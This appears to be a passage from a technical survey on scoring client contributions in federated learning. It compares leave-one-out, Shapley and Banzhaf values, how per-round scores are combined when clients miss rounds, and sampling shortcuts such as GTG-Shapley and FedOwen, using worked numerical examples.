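where the weights depend only on the size of the coalition, none of them is negative, and they add up to 1 over all the coalitions that the client could join. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both semivalues.

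The same is true of the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to study voting power. It gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. The next table shows how each score divides its weight among coalition sizes for five clients.

| Clients already present | Number of coalitions | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 6.25% |
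| 1 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 0% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 6.25% |

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives more weight to the middle sizes because more coalitions have those sizes.

In the five-client example, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical. B is absent from half of the coalitions that A could join, so A's average is again 5. The two scores differ when more than two clients are interchangeable. If $k$ clients all hold the data that A and B hold, each has a Shapley value of $10/k$ but a Banzhaf value of $10/2^{k-1}$. With ten such clients, each gets 1 point under Shapley and 0.02 under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value is therefore almost as poor as leave-one-out at revealing large groups of duplicates or colluding attackers.

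Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, describe a family of scores that connects leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. Suppose each client other than $i$ joins a coalition independently with probability $w$. The $w$-weighted Banzhaf value is client $i$'s expected marginal contribution to that coalition. At $w = 0.5$ it is the ordinary Banzhaf value, and at $w = 1$ it is the leave-one-out score, because every other client is always present. Averaging it evenly over all values of $w$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

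A adds 10 points only if B is absent, so its weighted Banzhaf value is $10(1-w)$. D's value is $-4(1-w)$, and both move linearly to zero as $w$ approaches 1. Leave-one-out is the case $w=1$, where both values are zero and the masking is complete.

Li and Yu also use a slightly stricter definition of a semivalue, which requires that adding a client who contributes nothing leaves everyone else's score unchanged. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all meet this requirement, so a free-rider who had no effect could not lower the others' scores.

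### The argument that the Banzhaf value resists noise

The example assumes that everyone knows each coalition's exact utility. In practice, training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give models with different accuracy. To study how this affects the scores of individual training examples, Wang and Jia scored 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training. The average correlation between the rankings from different runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

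This difference is striking, but one photograph affects a model so little that noise can easily hide its effect. A client with thousands of photographs should be easier to score.

Wang and Jia attribute the Banzhaf value's advantage to its equal weights. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two utilities, so an error in either one carries over in full. The Shapley value uses every coalition, but with five clients it gives a weight of 1/5 to the client's marginal contribution to the empty coalition and another 1/5 to its contribution to the other four clients together. The Banzhaf value gives every marginal contribution a weight of 1/16. If the errors in the coalitions' utilities are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in a client's score has a standard deviation of 1.41 points for leave-one-out, 0.46 for Shapley and 0.35 for Banzhaf.

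To make the argument general, Wang and Jia define a score's safety margin. Take any two clients whose average marginal contributions differ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of such a pair, where the size of the error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all coalitions. They prove that the margins are

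$$\tau \ \text{(leave-one-out)}, \qquad \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}} \ \text{(Shapley)}, \qquad \tau\,2^{n/2-1} \ \text{(Banzhaf)},$$

and that no other semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. For $\tau = 1$, the formulas give:

| Clients | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

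The Banzhaf value's advantage is very large for thousands of training examples but small for a few organisations. With five clients, its margin is about 15% larger than the Shapley value's. The table also overstates how much safer the Banzhaf value becomes as clients join, because more utilities can then be wrong. If every utility has an error of similar size, the total error grows in proportion to $2^{n/2}$. The Banzhaf margin grows at the same rate, while the other two fall behind.

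The safety margin also concerns the worst possible error, and real noise may follow a pattern. Li and Yu compared a range of weighted Banzhaf values and found that the ordinary one did not always give the most consistent rankings. They then analysed a simple model in which the noise depends on how many clients are present. Let $\sigma_{11}$ be the variance of the noise factor for a client who is absent, $\sigma_{22}$ the variance for one who is present, and $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance between the two factors. If $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

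$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}}.$$

If a client's presence doesn't affect the noise, $w^*$ is 0.5 and the ordinary Banzhaf value is best. But suppose models trained on more data vary less from run to run, so each absent client multiplies the noise variance by four. With no covariance, $w^*$ is then 0.8. Using 0.8 in the five-client example would lower A's score from 5 to 2 and shrink D's from −2 to −0.8. The weights that best resist noise can therefore make duplicates and colluding attackers harder to detect.

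Wang and Jia's practical tests also gave mixed results. When they used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, though it never beat the Shapley value by more than 2.4 percentage points. At finding mislabelled examples, it came first on only six of the 13 datasets, and its average F1 score was slightly lower than the Shapley value's, at 0.33 against 0.35, although Wang and Jia report that it was the best overall.

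### Small coalitions

Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley and Banzhaf values depend on how well very small coalitions would do, which is not always clear. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary linear regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. An analyst therefore has to decide what a smaller coalition is worth. They could switch to a method that works on less data, or treat the coalition as if it had no model. Both choices are defensible and neither changes the final model, but they can lead to quite different scores.

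The same thing can happen in the five-client example. Suppose the consortium decides that no client has enough data to train a usable model alone, so it sets the utility of every single-client coalition to zero. A and B's Shapley values each fall from 5 to 3.4 and C's falls from 6 to 5.4, while the attackers' values each rise from −2 to −0.1. D now gets credit for bringing a coalition up to two clients. If it joins when only A is present, for instance, the utility goes from 0 to 6.

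The Banzhaf value puts less weight on the smallest coalitions but does not avoid the problem. A and B would score 4.9 and C would score 6.4, and the attackers' scores would still rise from −2 to −0.4.

Changing the performance measure can also reorder the scores. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares how stable rankings of training examples are under such changes. On Titanic passenger records, the Banzhaf ranking was clearly more stable than the Shapley ranking because the performance measures agreed most about medium-sized coalitions. On a second dataset, the measures agreed about equally well at every coalition size, and the Banzhaf value had no clear advantage.

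## Adding up scores over rounds when clients miss some

To score clients over a whole training run, the server usually scores them in each round and adds up the results. But many clients miss rounds, and when they do, the server has no update to score. Researchers disagree about what score a client should get for a missed round.

### The federated Shapley value

Wang and colleagues proposed the most common way of adding up, the federated Shapley value. Let $I_t$ be the set of clients who take part in round $t$, and $m$ their number. For any coalition $S$ of these clients, $v_t(S)$ is the improvement in the shared model if the server averages only the updates from $S$ in that round. A client's score for the round is its Shapley value among the clients present:

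$$\phi_{i,t} = \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)\big] \quad \text{if } i \in I_t, \qquad \phi_{i,t} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Its score for the whole run is the sum $\phi_i = \sum_t \phi_{i,t}$.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold identical data, and a one-parameter model fits that data best when its parameter is 8. The parameter starts at 0, and each client moves its copy halfway to 8. The server picks two of the three clients in each round, and utility is how much closer the parameter gets to 8.

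| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter after the round | 4 | 6 | 7 | |
| Improvement | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A's score | 2 | 1 | absent, 0 | 3 |
| B's score | 2 | absent, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C's score | absent, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In round 1, A alone, B alone or both together would improve the model by 4 points, so each gets 2 points. They also split the smaller gains in later rounds equally.

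Wang and colleagues also define a federated leave-one-out score, which adds up each client's leave-one-out scores over the rounds and again gives absent clients zero. In this example, every client scores zero because the two clients in each round duplicate each other. But partial participation can reduce this masking. If the server picks three of ten clients at random each round, a client's duplicate is absent from 78% of the rounds in which that client takes part. In those rounds, leave-one-out gives the client full credit for what it adds, or full blame if the two are colluding attackers.

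### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that the federated Shapley value is the only score that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom within every round, and additivity for the totals. Efficiency here means that the scores of the clients present in a round add up to that round's improvement in the shared model. Since these improvements add up to the improvement over the whole run, the clients' totals do too. In the example, the totals add up to 7 because the parameter's distance from 8 falls from 8 to 1.

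The symmetry guarantee applies only to clients within the same round. A and C hold the same data and each take part in two rounds, yet A's total score is twice C's. This is consistent with the theorem, because A and C get the same score in round 2, the only round they share.

### Why early rounds inflate the scores

Models usually improve fastest at the start of training. Since the scores in each round must add up to that round's improvement, clients present in early rounds share a larger sum. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on handwritten digits, and they described the early scores as inflated. This problem is also why Pejo left the first round out of his scores.

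The inflation arises because the method holds all earlier rounds fixed. If each coalition instead trained from scratch, with its members taking part in the same rounds as before, any one client would get two rounds of training and reach 6, while any two would cover all three rounds and reach 7. The clients would then be interchangeable, so each would score 7/3, about 2.33. The federated Shapley value credits C on its own with only 2 + 1 = 3 points of improvement instead of 6, because the others made the easy gains before C joined.

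Kuznetsov and Wang, who propose a variant called the trajectory Shapley value, note that adding up round scores assumes the gains in different rounds are roughly independent. The gains in the example clearly are not, since round 2 brings 2 points only because round 1 has already brought 4.

Wang and colleagues tried a normalised variant, which divides the scores in each round by their norm (their overall size) before adding them up. If the norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, each client in the example gets 0.71 for every round it is present in, and all three clients total 1.41.

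The normalised variant loses efficiency and additivity. Efficiency fails because the totals in the example add up to 4.24 instead of 7. Additivity fails because adding a utility function to itself should double every score, but normalising cancels the doubling. Symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold within each round.

Giving up these two axioms matters little for detection, and Wang and colleagues report that normalising made clients with noisy labels easier to separate from the rest. But normalising has drawbacks even for detection. Late in training, two clients might score 0.01 and −0.01 by chance. Normalising turns these scores into 0.71 and −0.71, as large as those from a round in which the model improved a lot. It also limits the penalty for sabotage, since a client who ruins the model in a single round can lose at most 1 point.

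### Zero for an absent client

When the server picks clients at random, a client's score depends partly on luck. Fan and colleagues measured this effect with ten clients that held images of handwritten digits. Nine clients had mostly different digits, and the tenth had an exact copy of the first client's data. The server picked three clients in each of ten rounds, and they repeated the run 50 times. In 65% of runs, the scores of the two clients with identical data differed by more than half of the larger score.

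Unequal numbers of appearances explain only part of this. If every appearance had been worth the same amount, the difference would have been more than half in about 30% of runs, or 47% counting runs where one twin scored exactly half as much as the other. The rest presumably comes from when each twin took part and which other clients were present. Dividing each client's score by its number of rounds would therefore not be enough. In the one-parameter example, it would not change the relative scores, because every client took part in two rounds.

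The twins' expected scores are equal, so their averages over many runs would converge. But a federation normally trains its model only once. Longer training evens out how often each twin takes part, but it may not bring their scores much closer if most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds.

Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar bias with non-IID data. Clients that the server picked throughout training tended to score higher, and clients it rarely picked were more likely to have negative scores than they were with IID data. Wang and colleagues suspected that this bias was why the federated Shapley value did worse than leave-one-out at choosing a small share of non-IID clients to drop.

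### Filling in the missing utilities

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate what absent clients would have contributed. They call the result the completed federated Shapley value.

The method starts from a table with one row per round and one column per coalition. Each entry is $v_t(S)$, what the improvement in round $t$ would have been if the server had used only the updates from $S$. With the complete table, the server could calculate every client's Shapley value in every round. But it can only fill in the entries for coalitions whose members all took part in that round. With ten clients, 100 rounds and three clients per round, it can fill in 800 of the 102,400 entries.

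The table for the one-parameter example shows how the server could fill in the missing values. The table leaves out the empty coalition, whose utility is always zero.

| | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4 | 4 | ? | 4 | ? | ? | ? |
| Round 2 | 2 | ? | 2 | ? | 2 | ? | ? |
| Round 3 | ? | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | ? |

A's column suggests that round 1 was worth twice as much as round 2. C improved the model by 2 points in round 2, so it would probably have improved it by 4 in round 1.

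This inference works because the rows are multiples of one another, which means the table has rank 1. A table's rank is the smallest number $r$ for which every row is a weighted sum of the same $r$ basic rows. The lower the rank, the fewer known entries it takes to work out the others.

Fan and colleagues give two reasons to expect the table to have nearly low rank. Clients with similar data produce similar columns, and successive rounds produce similar rows because the shared model changes only slightly each round. They turn the second reason into a proof for convex losses without sharp changes. In the proof, the movement of the shared model and the change in training step size limit the difference between successive rows. If these limits add up to $L$ over the whole of training, about $L/\epsilon$ different rows are enough to approximate the whole table to within $\epsilon$.

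If the losses are also strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, the shared model converges quickly. The number of rows needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of clients.

Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions. Fan and colleagues therefore calculated complete tables for a logistic regression and two neural networks, each with ten clients and 100 rounds. In all three tables, a few basic rows accounted for most of the variation.

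To fill in the gaps, the server gives each round $t$ a list of $r$ numbers, $x_t$, and each coalition a list of $r$ numbers, $y_S$. It estimates each entry by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products, written $x_t \cdot y_S$. It chooses the numbers to minimise

$$\sum_t \sum_{S \subseteq I_t} \big(v_t(S) - x_t \cdot y_S\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_t \|x_t\|^2 + \sum_S \|y_S\|^2\Big).$$

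The first part measures the error on the known entries. The second part penalizes large numbers to reduce overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how a viewer would rate a film from past ratings by that viewer and others.

Someone has to choose $r$, and when Fan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 on handwritten digits, small values lost information and large ones tended to overfit. Once the table is complete, the server calculates every client's Shapley value for each round, as if no client had been absent, and adds up each client's values across rounds.

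### The round that everyone must attend

The last column of the example's table is empty because A, B and C never take part in the same round. Nothing in the table indicates how well the three would do together, and the penalty would push the column's estimate to zero. Fan and colleagues therefore require all clients to take part together in at least one round.

If all three clients take part in round 1, the server can fill in the whole table. Each client then scores 2.33, the same as if every coalition had trained from scratch.

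A full round with ten clients uses about as much communication as four ordinary rounds with three clients each. Fan and colleagues consider this acceptable. A full round is reasonable when the clients are a few organisations, but hardly possible when they are millions of phones.

One full round also provides little information about large coalitions. With ten clients and three per ordinary round, 848 of the 1,024 coalitions have more than three members, so the server gets only one entry for each of them, from the full round. If $r$ is greater than 1, that entry alone cannot determine the coalition's $r$ numbers, so they also depend on the penalty.

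The method still did well in Fan and colleagues' experiments. They repeated the test with identical clients on four datasets, and in each one those clients' completed scores were generally closer together than their federated Shapley values. In another test, they added noise to a different share of each of ten clients' data, from 0% to 45% in steps of five percentage points. The completed scores ranked the clients by noise almost as accurately as scores from the true table did, and more accurately than the federated Shapley values did.

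### The fairness bound and the cost

Fan and colleagues also state a fairness guarantee. Each coalition has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in its estimated utilities over all rounds, and $\delta$ is the largest of these totals. Under the guarantee, two clients who make the same contributions get scores that differ by at most $4\delta/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients. The same limit applies to the score of a client who contributes nothing and to violations of additivity.

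The proof contains a mistake, and the limit should be $4\delta$. Errors in the table affect a client's score through the weights $1/\binom{N-1}{|S|}$. The proof uses a sum of 1 for these weights, but they add up to 1 for each coalition size, and so to $N$ in total, which cancels the division by $N$. For example, suppose clients A and B are identical, but the estimates are $\delta$ too high for every coalition that contains A but not B, and $\delta$ too low for every coalition that contains B but not A. Their scores will then differ by $2\delta$ however many clients there are, while the published limit for ten clients is only $0.4\delta$.

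Perfect estimates still give identical clients identical scores, but a larger federation doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The server can't calculate $\delta$ because it doesn't know the true values of the missing entries.

The number of columns doubles with each extra client, so the full table soon becomes too large. Fan and colleagues reduce it by permutation sampling, in which they draw joining orders at random and keep only the coalitions that occur in them. About $N \log N$ orders are enough for a good approximation, so time and memory are roughly proportional to $T N^2 \log N$ for $N$ clients and $T$ rounds. Most of the computing time is spent testing coalitions' models on the validation set. When 30% of clients took part in each round, the completed score took roughly three times as long to compute as the federated Shapley value.

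### Scoring only the updates that clients sent

*History-Aware and Dynamic Client Contribution in Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Basu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a client should score zero in any round it misses. Its method, FLContrib, uses the fact that the shared model after each round depends only on the previous model and that round's updates. FLContrib splits the total improvement by round, and by additivity a client's total score is the sum of its scores for each round. An absent client has no update, so adding it to a coalition leaves the coalition's model unchanged, and the null-player axiom gives it a score of zero for that round.

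This argument is valid if contribution means the effect of the updates clients actually sent, but Fan and colleagues want to value a client's data, including what it would have added if the server had picked that client. A score of zero for a missed round is reasonable if a consortium pays its members for the training they do. If it pays them for the quality of their data, and the server decides who takes part, the completed score is fairer in principle.

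FLContrib also divides the utility of the starting model equally among the clients. If the model starts with an accuracy of 10% and there are ten clients, each client, including any free-rider, gets one percentage point before training begins. Scoring only the improvement over the starting model would be simpler.

FLContrib keeps each client's scores from every round, so the server can detect when a client's behaviour changes. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Fan and colleagues' method must recompute the whole table to score a new round.

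To save time, FLContrib can calculate Shapley values in only some of the rounds, favouring those in which the model changed a lot. One version also favours rounds that allow it to score as many clients as possible, and another tries to score all clients in a similar share of the rounds they attended. The server chooses the rounds by solving an optimisation problem with a limit on the number of rounds. Since the choice depends on how much the model changed in every round, the server has to store the updates until training is over and choose then.

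Ghosh and colleagues compared several methods on 132 training runs with 4 to 64 clients, half of whom took part in each round. FLContrib and an adapted version of Liu and colleagues' GTG-Shapley each finished scoring 125 runs within the 12,000-second limit, although GTG-Shapley's slowest run took longer than FLContrib's. Fan and colleagues' method finished 84.

They also report that Fan and colleagues' method had the larger errors, but this comparison is not quite fair because they measured error against exact scores that give clients zero for rounds they miss. A method designed to give absent clients some credit will differ from those scores even if its estimates are perfect. GTG-Shapley is a better comparison. It had smaller errors than FLContrib when utility was based on loss, and larger errors when utility was based on accuracy.

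### Clients who join late or leave

A client can miss rounds because it wasn't randomly selected or because it chose to join late. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* that early members should earn more for equally good data, because they take a bigger risk and encourage others who are waiting to see whether the project will succeed. The paper is about parties who pool their data, but the question of whether to reward joining early also arises in federated learning.

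Dividing a party's Shapley value by its joining time can leave it worse off than working alone. Suppose two parties can each reach a utility of 0.2 alone and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one joins four periods after the other and its value is divided by five, it gets 0.1, less than the 0.2 it could reach alone. Chen, Pham and colleagues instead divide the project into time intervals, reward the parties present in each one, and add up the rewards, weighted by each interval's importance. This resembles adding up round scores, except that the parties can choose the weights. Under the federated Shapley value, the reward for joining early depends on how quickly the model happened to improve.

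In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026) also credit clients for the later effects of their updates. They score each training example by its immediate effect on the validation loss plus a "ripple" term, which estimates its effect on the shared model in later rounds. To calculate this term, they estimate how much of a small change in the parameters survives each round of training. A client that leaves keeps earning credit for its past updates, up to a set number of rounds. In their experiments, most ripple values stopped changing after about 20 rounds.

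In the one-parameter example, the updates in round 1 raise the parameter by 4. Each later round closes half of the remaining gap to 8, so the effect of round 1 shrinks to 2 after round 2 and 1 after round 3. Ripple Shapley adds up these effects, so round 1 gets a credit of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, round 2 gets 3 and round 3 gets 1. It therefore favours early rounds even more than the federated Shapley value does. Yet all three rounds matter equally to the final model, because skipping any one would leave the parameter at 6 instead of 7.

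Zeng and colleagues accept that two clients with identical data will get different values if one joins early and the other joins in the final rounds, and they compare this to the advantage of entering a market first. Their method is fast. Over 100 rounds, training and scoring together took about twice as long as training alone. However, the clients calculate the immediate effects themselves and report them to the server, so a client whose payment depends on its score has a reason to exaggerate them.

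Another option is to select newcomers more often so they can catch up, as Vucinich, Zhu and Meneghetti (2025) do in *An Approach to Enhancing Fairness in a Dynamically Growing Federated Learning Environment*. In one version, the server picks a newcomer every round until it has taken part about as often as the average existing client had when the newcomer joined. In another, the newcomer's extra chance of selection shrinks each round.

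The experiment used handwritten digits, with ten initial clients and 25 rounds, and added one client at round 10 and another at round 15. The version with a slowly shrinking chance worked best. It reduced the average gap between the first newcomer's federated Shapley value and the other clients' values from 0.035 to 0.020, but the second newcomer's gap only fell from 0.082 to 0.080. This is probably because the model was improving very little by round 15, so extra rounds added almost nothing to the second newcomer's value. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the clients held different digits and may not have been equally useful.

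Vucinich and colleagues also propose a way to update all clients' scores when a new client joins, without recalculating them from scratch. They leave the case where a client quits to future work. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) studies parties whose data are random samples, and it also leaves random participation in federated learning to future work.

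## What the scores cost and how the cost is cut

The work needed to calculate a score depends mainly on how many coalitions it uses and whether the clients have to train a new model for each one. Ten clients form 1,024 coalitions, including the empty one. The starting model serves for the empty coalition and the final shared model for all ten clients, so the clients would have to train the other 1,022 models to calculate Shapley values by retraining.

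With recombination, the server trains no models, but it has to test every coalition's model on the validation set in every round, which takes 102,400 evaluations over 100 rounds. Leave-one-out needs only 11 evaluations per round, one for the shared model and one for each model that leaves out one client.

| Score, over 100 rounds | 10 clients | 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley by retraining | 1,022 training runs | 1,048,574 training runs |
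| Leave-one-out by retraining | 10 training runs | 20 training runs |
| Shapley by recombination | 102,400 evaluations | 104,857,600 evaluations |
| Leave-one-out by recombination | 1,100 evaluations | 2,100 evaluations |

If only some clients take part in each round, the amount of computation needed for the federated Shapley value depends only on how many take part, so it can be much lower.

Evaluating a model takes much less computation than training one, but the total can still be large. When Liu and colleagues calculated recombined Shapley values for ten clients, testing the models took about 98.5% of the time. In *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025) timed retraining and recombination on handwritten characters, with ten clients and a simple neural network. Retraining a model for every coalition took about 27 hours, while a version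 of multi-round recombination took about one hour. Ten organisations that accept recombined scores may therefore not need a shortcut, but twenty clients form about a thousand times as many coalitions.

### Sampling joining orders

The oldest shortcut is permutation sampling. The server draws a random joining order, adds the clients one by one, and records how much the utility changes each time. It repeats this for many orders and averages each client's changes. Each order takes one evaluation per client, and the estimate is unbiased because the Shapley value is a client's average change over all possible orders.

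In the five-client example, A adds either 10 points or nothing, with equal probability. The standard deviation of its estimated score is 5 points after one order and 0.5 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. C adds 6 points in every order, so a single order gives its exact score.

Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose $m$ clients take part in a round and no marginal contribution is larger than $r$ in either direction. To keep every client's error within $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, the server needs

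$$m\,\frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

evaluations per round. (Liu and colleagues quote the same expression as a number of orders, which would make it $m$ times as expensive.) The table uses a utility between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05.

| Clients in the round | Evaluations for the exact value | Evaluations the bound asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 48,000 |
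| 17 | 131,072 | 89,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 107,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 660,000 |

For ten clients, the bound requires 47 times as many evaluations as the exact calculation. It requires fewer only when there are at least 17 clients. With ten clients, a server that stores the utilities it has already measured would evaluate at most 1,024 different coalitions, but if it evaluates them all, it might as well calculate the exact value.

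An error of 0.05 is also large. Ten clients who share a utility of at most 1 have an average score of at most 0.1, so the error could be half of a typical score. That might be accurate enough to spot a very bad client, but not to divide money. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 25 times as many evaluations.

The bound covers the worst case, and real marginal contributions usually vary much less. Most methods use far fewer orders and give up the guarantee.

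### Comparing clients by group testing

Group testing, which Wang and colleagues adapted from earlier work on valuing data, uses each evaluation to learn about all the clients, whereas permutation sampling uses it to learn about only one. The server picks a random coalition and measures its utility. For any two clients A and B, the result counts in A's favour if the coalition contains A but not B, in B's favour if it contains B but not A, and not at all otherwise.

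For this to give differences between Shapley values, the server has to draw coalition sizes with the right probabilities. With $n$ clients, the probability of size $k$ must be proportional to $1/k + 1/(n-k)$, which favours very small and very large coalitions. With ten clients, sizes 1 and 9 each come up about 20% of the time and size 5 about 7%. Then

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = Z\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(S)\,\big([i \in S] - [j \in S]\big)\big], \qquad Z = 2\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big).$$

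The differences alone do not determine the scores, so the server estimates one client's Shapley value by permutation sampling and uses the differences to calculate the others.

According to Wang and colleagues, group testing takes on the order of $(\log m)^2$ evaluations, compared with $m \log m$ for permutation sampling. They recommend it only when many clients take part in each round, because its constant factor is larger. With the same error and failure probability as before, their formula requires more than 5,900 evaluations just to score the one reference client. For up to 12 clients, calculating every score exactly takes fewer evaluations than that.

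Group testing can be very inaccurate on a small budget. Wei and colleagues compared it with exact retrained values for ten clients, using the relative error $\|\hat\phi - \phi\| / \|\phi\|$, where $\phi$ is the list of true scores, $\hat\phi$ is the list of estimates, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. With a budget of 32 samples, group testing had an error of about 0.86, barely better than giving every client a score of zero, which has an error of 1.

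### Skipping rounds and stopping early

GTG-Shapley, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, is still a common baseline. It combines recombination with three ways of saving evaluations. ("GTG" stands for "guided truncation gradient".) In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It compares the shared model before and after the round. If the utility has changed by no more than a set threshold, it skips the round and gives every client zero.
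2. Otherwise, it draws joining orders in which the clients take turns in the first few positions. The rest of each order is random.
3. It adds the clients one by one, but stops as soon as the coalition's utility is within a second threshold of the utility of all the clients together. The remaining clients get zero for that order.
4. It keeps drawing orders until the scores settle, which Liu and colleagues define as an average difference of less than 5% from the last ten estimates.

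The guided orders in step 2 matter because the first client to join usually gets most of the credit. If one client happens to come first too often, its score will be too high.

The thresholds are reliable only if a small total change means small individual contributions, which isn't the case when good and bad clients cancel each other out. If one client improves the model by 3 points in a round and another makes it worse by 3, the server skips the round and neither gets a score. The five-client example shows the same problem within a round. All the clients together reach 12 points and A alone reaches 10, so with a threshold of 3 points, the server would stop after A. It would miss both the 6 points that C adds and the 4 that the attackers take away. The same would happen in every order that starts with A or B, so C's score would fall from 6 to 3.6, and the attackers' scores would shrink from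 −2 to −1.2.

With ten clients who had the same mix of digits and equal amounts of data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the next-fastest method, an earlier form of recombination that also skips rounds. How much time it saves depends on the data. If the first client in each order brings nearly all of the improvement, the server can stop there, and the number of evaluations hardly grows with the number of clients. When clients' data differ more, the server has to evaluate more of each order.

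Chen and colleagues, who did not help develop GTG-Shapley, included it in their test of removing the top-ranked clients. In most settings, model accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the clients were ranked by GTG-Shapley or by full multi-round recombination. The shortcuts therefore seem to add little error to the scores beyond what recombination already introduces.

### Balancing the sample

The server can also reduce error with paired sampling, which uses each random order together with its reverse. A client that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so the effects of its position tend to average out. In the five-client example, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. A, for instance, adds 10 points in one and nothing in the other, which averages to 5. The result is exact only because no overlap in the example involves more than two clients, but pairing often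 reduces error in other cases too.

Structured sampling goes further by making each client appear equally often in every position. Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining a model for each sampled coalition. When clients had different amounts of data, plain random orders with early stopping ranked them little better than chance. Structured sampling and guided orders both did better, though not as well as the exact Shapley value.

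Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling, which groups coalitions by size and samples from each group. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, so the server can estimate a client's average contribution at each size and then average those estimates.

They also compared two ways of measuring a contribution. The usual one compares a coalition with and without the client. The alternative compares the coalition with all the clients outside it, so one pair of evaluations gives information about every client. Averaged over all coalitions, both give the Shapley value, but estimates from the second can be much noisier. In the five-client example, A and C together reach 16 points, while B, D and E reach 6. The difference of 10 counts for A and C and against the other three, including B, whose data are as good as A's.

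Wei and colleagues prove that the usual comparison has lower variance in linear regression when all the data come from the same distribution. The proof assumes that an example has the same error under both models, so most of the noise cancels. This is a strong assumption, but they also measured lower variance with neural networks and three to ten clients.

### Sampling by probability of joining

FedOwen, which KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, propose, uses a formula that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. It expresses the Shapley value as the average of client $i$'s weighted Banzhaf values, $e_i(q)$, over all probabilities $q$ that another client joins:

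$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq.$$

The server can therefore choose a few values of $q$, draw some coalitions at each, and average the results.

KhademSohi and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but their experiments use only two probabilities, 0.5 and 1. With these two values, the formula gives the average of the ordinary Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score. In the five-client example, C would correctly get 6, but A would get 2.5 instead of 5 and D would get −1 instead of −2.

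The algorithm as printed instead selects clients with probability $q$ and adds only the selected ones, in random order, so a client gets no credit whenever it is left out. With the same two probabilities, A would get 4.4, C 4.5 and D −1.8. Using more probabilities would not correct the scores. With very many, A would get 3.3 and C 3, although C has the higher Shapley value.

FedOwen also stops early, by a rule much like GTG-Shapley's, and uses the saved evaluations for new samples. In the experiments, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, and every method was allowed 40 evaluations per round, compared with the 1,024 needed for exact values. Scoring took about 0.2 seconds per round.

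KhademSohi and colleagues used the scores to select and weight clients, then judged each method by the final model's accuracy. FedOwen beat plain permutation sampling in 28 of 30 settings, but the median gain was only about half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.2 points. The headline gain of up to 23% is over weaker methods. These results suggest that the scores are useful for training, but they do not show how close the scores are to Shapley values. A method can help select clients without being accurate enough to set their payments.

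### Using only small coalitions

Wei and colleagues observed that the first few clients usually bring most of the improvement, so their method, importance-pruned stratified sampling (IPSS), ignores large coalitions. The server limits the number of coalitions it evaluates and starts with the smallest, taking the empty coalition, then every single client, then every pair, and so on. When it can't evaluate every coalition of the next size within that limit, it samples some of them so that each client appears equally often. It treats all contributions to larger coalitions as zero.

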